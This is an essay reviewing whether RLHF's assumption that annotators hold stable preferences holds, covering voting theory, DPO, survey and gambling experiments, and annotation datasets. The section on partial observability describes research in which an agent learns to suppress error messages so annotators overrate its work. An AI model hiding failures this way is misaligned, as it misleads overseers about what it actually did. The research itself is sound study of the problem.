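Annotators who are each consistent can still form majority preferences that no reward can represent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and no scores can reproduce it, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward agreeing with every majority exists exactly when the majority preferences are transitive.

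Training still produces scores. The best fit makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. The equation comes from setting the slope of the loss to zero, assuming annotators compare every pair equally often. In the cycle, each answer wins two-thirds of the votes against one rival and one-third against the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores give the same total because they predict one-half against each rival, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts an even split for every pair.

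If annotators had no opinion and chose by tossing a coin, the outputs would receive equal scores over many comparisons. Equal scores can therefore occur even when the first assumption, that people have preferences about the outputs, is false.

Because OpenAI had annotators rank the answers, no single annotator's data contained cycles, but pooling rankings from different annotators can still create them. Usually only one annotator ranked the answers to a given prompt, so a cycle would be spread over several similar prompts and nobody would notice it.

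*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes replacing the single score with a model that compares two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. Training then aims for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. That seems fair to the three annotators, although a user who asks the same question twice may get conflicting answers.

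### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Now suppose that 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. On average, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 4. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores A $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher than B. Training therefore favors A, although B is worth almost seven times as much on average.

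This example assumes that people never make mistakes. If each person instead makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their own utilities, the majority, whose preference is mild, picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost never does. A then wins about 44% of the comparisons, so B comes out ahead. Mistakes carry information about how strong a preference is, because people make more of them when their preference is weak.

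However, the comparisons carry only limited information about how strongly people prefer an option. If the mild majority grows to 70%, A wins 51% of the time even with these errors, although its average value is 0.7 and B's is 3. Members of the minority already choose B nearly every time, so caring ten times as much could not make them choose it much more often.

Averages like these assume that a point of utility means the same for everyone, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such comparison between people needs its own moral justification. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) illustrate the problem without relying on exact numbers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, they describe an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students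 pay for college. Training on these users' choices makes the assistant mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little time but may keep a poorer student from attending college.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, mood, or criterion for judging. They proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The name comes from an election rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The result follows from the equation for the cycle. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must get a higher score.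 The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

A Borda count between two answers is a majority vote, but adding a third answer can change which of the first two scores higher. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and developers add C, a clumsier version of B. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model now scores B above A, even though everyone's preference between the two is unchanged. Since developers usually take the answers from their own models, the mix of answers those models produce can affect which one scores highest.

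Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by ranking B last, below answers they consider worse. A paid annotator has little motive to do this, but an activist rating a public chatbot might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning still recovers the order of average utilities if hidden differences add independent random variation of the same kind to every answer. Errors from fatigue might roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because income matters a great deal for one kind of answer and hardly at all for others. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone when context is hidden.

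They tested the idea on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and another on both, then used the models to score responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. The combined model's training data did not include which question the annotators had been answering. When the researchers trained a combined model to predict a range of scores for each answer and used the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary combined model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models to see whether it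 became harder to trick.

### What voting theory adds

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers standards for judging such results. As Lambert recalls, Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule can satisfy a few basic fairness criteria at once. A developer who combines annotators' choices is therefore using a voting rule, even if unintentionally, and that rule must fail at least one of the criteria.

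*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two criteria. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the scores give the same ranking. The example with the clumsy copy violates the second criterion, because majorities rank the answers A, B, C and the reward model puts B first. Whether this is a defect is debatable, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people like A least.

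Violating Pareto optimality is harder to defend. A reward model that can give any score to any answer respects unanimous preferences, but Ge and colleagues proved that this is not guaranteed when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Because the same weights apply to every comparison, the weights that fit best overall may contradict a unanimous preference. They also devised a rule that satisfies both criteria. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that the violation cannot occur with complete comparisons of three answers whose features do not lie on a line. Limiting the size of the weights can make it possible again, even with only one annotator. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines how small an adjustment to individual answers' scores would satisfy the criteria. These proofs show that a standard training loss does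 not prevent a reward model from overriding unanimous judgments. They do not show that deployed models do so, because real reward models learn their features along with the weights.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead measured the damage as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers. They assumed that utilities range from 0 to 1 and that people choose with Bradley–Terry errors. If people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, their formula implies that no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. When people choose very reliably, RLHF guarantees roughly half as much as Nash learning or less, and the KL penalty can make its worst case far worse.

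These are worst cases, and ordinary data may be far less extreme. Nash learning does not always solve the problem either. In the 60–40 example with reliable choosers, it also picks A, because A beats B head to head. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues more broadly against always giving the answer with the highest Borda count when a group has no consensus, since a single fixed answer cannot reflect the division.

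### When annotators see only part of the work

The arguments so far assume that people know what they are comparing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, an annotator sees some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the work by its expected value given that belief. The annotator is otherwise ideal, with fixed preferences and no errors beyond those in the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF treats the annotator's choices as judgments of what happened, so it learns to reward work that looks good to the annotator.

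Lang and colleagues proved that if the policy that looks best to the annotator is not actually the best one, it has at least one of two faults. It may lead the annotator to overestimate it more than they would the best policy, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may give up some real quality to avoid being underestimated, which the paper calls overjustification. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving the adviser no time to discuss what to do next.

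In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and the annotator sees only a log. The agent can turn off error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the failure. An annotator who rarely suspects hiding will prefer the silent log to an error message, so the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, successful installations leave no message by default, and a suspicious annotator assumes that the agent skipped the step. The agent learns to print a long log that the annotator would rather not read. In simulations of both cases, the agent's behavior changed at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

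If developers knew what annotators believed about the hidden part, they could correct for those beliefs. This correction produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases. But in the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the comparisons contain no separate information about how much the annotator would mind the agent turning them off.

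This breaks the second link, the assumption that annotation elicits people's preferences. The annotator has a stable preference about what the agent did, but the recorded choice reflects what the agent appeared to do. This problem is harder to fix than that of Anthropic's annotators rewarding dead URLs, because those annotators could have clicked the URLs to check them.

### Direct Preference Optimization keeps the assumption

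Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to do this in 2023 with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. A short derivation shows that DPO still has the problems of scores.

Ordinary RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. For any reward $r$, that policy has a known form:

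$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives each answer $y$ some probability. The best policy multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

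Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Writing $s(x,y)$ for what remains of each reward, $\beta\log\left[\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$, gives:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

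DPO adjusts the policy to make the annotators' choices probable under this formula. Its loss is the InstructGPT reward model's loss with a log ratio in place of the score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, for the preferred answer to lead by one point of reward, the policy's odds of producing it rather than the other answer must rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Over a 100-token answer, that is an increase of only about 10% per token.

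In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing, and answering single requests, and was much simpler to run. But DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy serving as its own reward model. In the three-way cycle, all the implied scores are equal, so the best policy is the starting model. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, and Lang and colleagues' argument also applies to DPO.

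### What an annotator's choice stands for

So far, each choice has counted as a report of what the annotator prefers, but developers may want something else from it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence model, their choices help establish a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. In the authority model, annotators have standing to decide, somewhat like a small legislature drawn at random from the public, and their choices count because of who they are.

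The right way to hire and manage annotators depends on their role. Designers who want annotators to extend their own judgment should hire people who agree with them and overrule those who don't. To establish a medical fact, designers should hire people with medical knowledge. If annotators are supposed to have authority, they should represent the public, and dismissing them for disagreeing would take that authority away.

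Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 project as extension, because the researchers screened annotators for agreement and said they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences. Anthropic's project looks more like evidence, since it relied on annotators' own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless". Neither project fits its category exactly. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard examples with annotators, which mixed the researchers' opinions into the evidence. OpenAI's general instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left it unclear whose standards applied, so two careful annotators could read it differently and answer different questions.

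The first link matters less under extension, because an annotator who doesn't care whether a summary mentions dates can still apply a rule that it should. Only the designers need to have preferences, though they may disagree among themselves.

It also matters less when the choices are evidence about a fact. Annotators then need to be right more often than wrong. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. Annotators who have no view and answer at random weaken this evidence but don't bias it. But if annotators all lean toward the kinder or more confident answer, their errors are no longer independent, and adding more annotators makes the wrong answer look more certain.

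The first link is fully important again when developers want evidence of what a community prefers, because there must be preferences to find. It is also important when annotators decide by authority, since it is hard to see why a decision should bind anyone if the annotator would have decided the other way a week later for no particular reason. Coyne would leave an assistant's tone largely to its designers, dosages to people with relevant knowledge, offensiveness to community standards, and whether to take a stance on a political controversy to authority. The questions of value and harm that worry Ghafouri and colleagues fall mostly into the last two groups, where the first link matters most.

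### Preferences as a target and as an approximation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be the wrong target even if developers could measure them perfectly. People form preferences from reasons and values, but a choice between two answers doesn't record the reasons. Two annotators might both prefer a short answer, one because it is accurate and the other because it is quick to read. They would disagree about a short answer that was wrong, and their earlier choices would not predict this. Preferences also change, sometimes through reflection and sometimes through addiction or oppression, and a theory based only on preferences provides no way to decide which changes to respect. Combining different people's preferences can also cause harm. If most annotators overlook a certain kind of discrimination, the reward model will learn not to penalize it.

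They propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as what makes a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also objects that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than report what they personally want. Those judgments are data about a standard. On this view, much of RLHF is already close to what they recommend but is badly described. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving math homework, where people can usually weigh cost against comfort or correctness against length.

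Defenders of RLHF can argue that the Bradley–Terry model can be a useful approximation even if it isn't true of every judgment and people don't carry scores in their heads. Pukdee and colleagues worked out that when the model is false, training finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If most comparisons are between a plainly better answer and a plainly worse one, the scores will usually put those answers in the right order, even if they get contested cases wrong.

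Because of this weighting, the approximation is likely to be poor for rare kinds of comparison. If one comparison in fifty involves a contested moral question, the reward model can get all of those wrong with little effect on the total error. Training also pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers that nobody has compared, where the fit guarantees nothing. And a close fit to people's choices is only as good as the choices themselves. In the 60–40 example with reliable choosers, the reward model predicts exactly how often A will win, 60% of the time, but gives A the higher score even though A has the lower average value.

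## Psychology and survey experiments: do people have preferences to report?

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores whether or not people had preferences before choosing. Political scientists and psychologists began studying whether people have such preferences decades before anyone trained a reward model. Their participants answered questions about government policy or chose between gambles rather than comparing chatbot answers, so the findings apply to the first link only by analogy.

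### Answers that change as if at random

In the late 1950s, interviewers for an American election study asked the same people the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in a 1964 essay that, on a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

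Converse found that the first interview predicted answers in the third as well as the second interview did. If opinions had drifted over the years, the second should have predicted them better, because it was more recent. He proposed that some people held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. This model fit almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, which Converse had picked as the most likely to fit. It fit other questions somewhat less well, and he supposed that a small group had really changed their views on those.

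Some arithmetic shows how few opinions the model implies. If a share $s$ of people never change sides and the rest toss a coin each time, the share who give the same answer twice is:

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

For this to equal 65%, $s$ must be 30%. The other 70% have non-attitudes, and half of them repeat their answer by chance, so more than half of the people who look consistent would have no opinion. Converse noted that his model could estimate how many people repeated their answer by chance, but not which ones.

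People's party loyalties changed much less than their views on policy, and their views on jobs and racial discrimination changed less than their views on foreign aid. Converse also found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave answers on that topic that were nearly as stable as party loyalty.

### Whether to blame the people or the questions

In Achen's (1975) model, people have real attitudes, but vague question wording and answer categories add error each time they respond. When he reanalyzed the data and allowed for this error, nearly all the inconsistency in their answers disappeared.

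Achen's account can also explain why answers in the first interview predicted answers in the third as well as answers in the second did. If nobody's attitude changes but error makes up half of the variation in answers, the correlation between any two interviews will be 0.5, whether they are two years apart or four. Stable attitudes and bad questions would therefore produce the same pattern that led Converse to infer random answers.

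Converse had considered this objection in 1964. He replied that people who cared about the subject gave steady answers to the same questions, so the wording could not be the whole problem. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, criticized both sides. They thought Converse's claim was too extreme for all but very abstract issues, and that those who blamed measurement error had hardly explained what the error consisted of. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed people three times, and found that it depended partly on features of the question, such as the number of answer options. Other researchers have found steadier opinions by averaging several questions on a broad theme, though the dispute continues. Converse himself later wrote, in *Democratic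 theory and electoral reality* (2006), that others had misinterpreted his argument and that newer data called for some revisions.

The two explanations call for different remedies in RLHF. If Achen is right, the failure is in the second link, and clearer instructions would help. If Converse is right about a given question, the failure is in the first link, and the only remedies are to ask different people or drop the question.

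### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman offered a third explanation. They argued that most people have reasons for favoring both sides of an issue, and that when asked a question, they average over the reasons that come to mind. People are more likely to think of reasons they have encountered recently. Zaller developed the idea in a book the same year, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, but later acknowledged that the book had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape.

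One survey respondent, a teacher, strongly favored more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had a reason each time, so neither answer was random.

Yet such a person can look almost like someone with no opinion. Suppose somebody has six reasons for a policy and four against it, and answers based on whichever comes to mind first. Two interviews will produce the same answer with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, compared with 0.5 for someone who answers by coin toss. The lean toward the policy would show up over many interviews, but almost certainly not over two.

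Zaller and Feldman's evidence came partly from a 1987 survey, in which interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and 360 in June. Just after answering a policy question, some people described what had gone through their minds, and between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed signs of being torn. Others discussed the ideas in the question before answering, and about three-quarters of them showed signs of being torn. Comments made after answering matched people's answers more closely than comments made beforehand. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of this difference to coding errors, but some people may also have been justifying an answer they had just given.

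The theory also explains why earlier questions change later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia, 73% were willing. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. Better-informed people show such effects too.

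Even people who have opinions may not report them accurately, because answering well takes effort. Some settle for an answer that is merely acceptable, which the survey researcher Jon Krosnick called satisficing. They might pick the first reasonable option or agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. Hard questions and low motivation make this more likely. If a satisficer has a view that a more careful answer would have revealed, the second link has failed, not the first.

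Some people choose "don't know" because they have no opinion, and others because they would rather not work one out, so offering the option is an imperfect way to screen out non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Krosnick's finding that it changes the distribution of answers dramatically. Christiano and colleagues' annotators could also avoid thinking about a comparison by marking the two clips as impossible to compare.

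### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Psychologists found a different kind of inconsistency, one that goes predictably in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of gambles such as this one:

- The safer gamble gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
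- The riskier gamble gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both gambles are worth about $3.95 on average. For each pair, the students chose the gamble they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If a person has a single underlying preference, the gamble they choose should also get the higher price.

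Of the 173 students, 127 broke this rule in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble, by asking a higher price for the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of students never made it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student had one true preference and made random slips in both tasks, but no version of it could produce this asymmetry. The students were not indifferent either, since they rated their preferences as strong on average, and just as strong when they later reversed them.

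Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use the same information differently when they price a gamble than when they choose between two. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downward for the chance of losing, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the gamble with the big prize. People choosing between two gambles have no such starting point. One student explained that the price had changed because the gamble "wasn't being compared with something".

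In a smaller experiment, 14 students received careful instructions and played for real money. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave way only after seeing how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the riskier gamble at the high price they had put on it, trade it for the safer one they preferred, buy that back at their lower price, and start again. The last two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

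### The same outcomes in different words

The wording of the options can matter as much as the type of response. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

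Each student answered only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same shift among university faculty and physicians. However, "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, in which case the descriptions are not quite equivalent.

Another of their experiments did not depend on this kind of wording. People made two choices, one between gains and one between losses. Considering each choice separately, 73% picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another pair would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. The first group's choices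 were thus a poor guide to what people want once they can see the whole result. Annotators also make their choices separately, without seeing the overall behavior those choices will produce.

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded that people often construct preferences while answering, and do not just reveal ones they already had. If different ways of asking about preferences produce different orders, he asked, "in what sense do they exist?" Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they worked toward a decision, then returned to their earlier state within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. They suggested that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them later.

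### Incentives, practice and feedback

Economists had reason to doubt these results, since much of their theory assumes stable preferences. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They offered real incentives and varied the procedure to rule out simpler explanations, but the reversals remained. Collins and James (2015) confirm this. Incentives appeared to make reversals more common, although later work has questioned how researchers measured this effect.

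Repetition had more effect. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), people bid for gambles in an auction with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round with or without financial incentives. By the fifth round, bids mostly agreed with choices, and reversals in the predicted direction were no longer more common than the opposite kind. A pricing task that people did alone gave similar results at first but different ones by the fifth repetition, so repetition alone does not explain the improvement.

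Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, named in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people facing an unfamiliar choice may act erratically, but with practice and feedback they find out what they want and their choices become stable. On this view, the early inconsistencies are part of learning and don't show that people lack preferences. However, stable answers after practice don't prove that the preference was there from the start. Bidders in an auction, for example, might also be learning what prices are normal.

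A position between Plott's and Converse's is that people have real values but no complete ranking of the options. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* describes citizens as having "attitudes but not preferences". A person might want both lower taxes and better schools but have no settled view on a bill that trades one for the other.

### What asking again can detect

Asking the same person the same question later is the most direct check for non-attitudes. Two rounds are not enough to separate random answers from real changes of mind, which is why Converse needed three. If the rounds are too close together, such as ten minutes apart, people may remember what they said.

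People can give stable answers without having a preference. A satisficer who always picks the first option will be consistent as long as the order stays the same. Preferences constructed while answering can also produce the same answer twice. If the number of lives saved stands out in a question, it will probably stand out again next month and lead the same person to the same choice. To test whether an answer reflects an existing preference, researchers therefore have to change something that should not matter, such as the wording, the order of the options or the type of response.

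Repeating a question doesn't help when people understand it differently. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator may have a firm preference and report it identically every time, but averaging their answers mixes measurements of three different qualities.

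To tell whether annotators have different values or only read a question differently, researchers need several questions and some knowledge of who answered them. If two groups of annotators agree on which answers are more informative and which are kinder, but disagree on which are more helpful, the word "helpful" probably means different things to them. Researchers can also ask annotators what they understood by the word. A developer who mistakes different readings for different values might build a separate model for each group when a clearer question would have been enough.

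| What lies behind the answer | Same question asked again | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion, answered at random | Often changes | Several repetitions |
| No opinion, answered by a fixed shortcut | Stays the same | Reverse the order of the options |
| Preference constructed while answering | May change or stay the same | Change the wording or type of response |
| Different understanding of the question | Stays the same | Compare groups on related questions; ask what the words mean |

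### How far this carries over to RLHF

Comparing two answers is in some ways easier than stating a view on foreign aid. The annotator has both texts on the screen and does not need to remember a political debate. If one answer to an arithmetic problem is right and the other is wrong, most people who can do the arithmetic will choose the same one next month. Cox and Grether also found fewer reversals when people chose between gambles than when they priced them, which gives some support for collecting comparisons instead of scores. But they tested only gambles, so it is an inference that the result also holds for paragraphs of advice.

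Comparison also distorts judgments. People who see two options together can easily weigh the features they can compare directly, and in a pair of chatbot answers these might be length and formatting more than accuracy. This too is an inference from the gambling experiments, where different features mattered when people chose between gambles than when they priced them.

Annotators also get far more practice than survey respondents, so Plott's hypothesis would suggest that their preferences settle down. But they get different feedback from the bidders in Cox and Grether's auction, who quickly saw the results of their bids. An annotator who picks the worse medical advice doesn't experience the consequences. When Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators feedback, it was based on their agreement with the researchers. Such practice could well make annotators' judgments more stable, but the judgments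 they settle on might be the researchers' rather than their own. That is a problem unless annotators are only meant to extend the designers' views.

Judgments of harm and political balance look more like Converse's questions. An annotator needs some idea of the reasonable positions on immigration to decide whether an answer about it is balanced, and has to imagine who will read instructions for picking a lock to decide whether they are harmful. OpenAI dropped its question about potential harm because it required so much speculation. If the survey findings carry over, annotators who rarely think about such subjects will answer less consistently than those who care about them, and each item will affect the judgment of the next. Tversky and Kahneman's result is also a reason to check whether people asked to pick the more harmful of two replies would rank them the same way as people asked to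 pick the less harmful one.

These predictions rest on a resemblance between tasks. The classic studies did not measure annotators, so their numbers should not be used as estimates for them. The figure of 13 in 20, for example, comes from Americans answering policy questions in the 1950s. Even if annotators often changed their answers, the reason would matter. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. Training on those choices becomes a problem if the other 25% are the cases in which A appeared second on the screen.

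## What existing annotation data show about consistency and disagreement

OpenAI's training annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. That figure could arise if annotators all want the same thing, often have no preference, or firmly want opposite things.

### Three ways to reach the same agreement rate

Suppose that all annotators share one preference about every pair but sometimes slip, so that each records it correctly with probability $p$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both slip:

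$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726$$

This gives $p \approx 0.84$. Disagreement is then only noise, and a majority of several annotators will usually be right.

Now suppose that annotators never slip but share a clear preference on only a fraction $c$ of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. The arithmetic is the same as for Converse's survey respondents:

$$c+\frac{1-c}{2}=0.726$$

This gives $c \approx 0.45$, so more than half the comparisons record non-attitudes.

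The same agreement rate could also come from two camps with firm and opposite preferences. If a share $q$ of annotators belongs to the larger camp, two annotators picked at random agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. This is the same equation as for slips, so the camps would split 84 to 16. Every recorded choice would then correctly reflect the annotator's preference, and a model trained on the majority's choices would not reflect the preferences of about a sixth of the annotators.

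Asking the same people again would identify the camps, because their members would repeat every choice, while people who slip or toss coins would repeat only 72.6% of theirs. To tell slips from coin tosses, developers need many annotators on each pair. Three are too few, because when three people make a two-way choice, the rate of unanimity follows directly from the rate of agreement between two of them, so it is 59% for camps, slips and coin tosses alike. With ten annotators, the rate of unanimity differs greatly between slips and coin tosses.

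| What the annotators are like | Same person asked again | Ten annotators on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| One shared preference, recorded correctly 84% of the time | Repeats 73% of choices | Unanimous on 17% of pairs |
| Clear preference on 45% of pairs, coin toss on the rest | Repeats every choice on the clear pairs, half on the rest | Unanimous on 45% of pairs |
| Two firm camps, 84 to 16 | Repeats every choice | Unanimous on 17% of pairs, with the same people dissenting |

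Real annotators are probably a mixture. Only one person labeled most of OpenAI's comparisons, so those data cannot show what the mixture was.

### Looking for repeated judgments in old data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had judged the same thing twice. For one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, partly about their values and about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. In later turns, the highest-rated model gave two answers to each message, and the participant rated both.

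The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model wrote the prompts at graded levels of harm, and the researchers deliberately chose many borderline ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points, because that gap exceeded roughly one standard deviation of within-annotator variation. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

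Both percentages include many differences that are not inconsistencies. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other pairs, people gave different scores to different answers, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in four of those pairs. Going by the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 large gaps were in the expected direction. Embeddings are also an imperfect test of whether two texts mean the same thing. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.42 between embedding similarity and people's judgments of whether two chatbot answers meant similar things.

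In a robustness check by Ghafouri and colleagues, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate of 20%. The check apparently uses a different, larger set of pairs. Pooling its 43,933 pairs, which gives more weight to people with more pairs, still produces a rate of 54.9%, so the use of a median explains little of the gap. Most of these pairs probably compare different answers to the same prompt, since four answers to one opening message already make six pairs. If so, the 56.4% mostly reflects people liking some answers more than others.

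### The 44 repeated answers

The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases). One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and 15.
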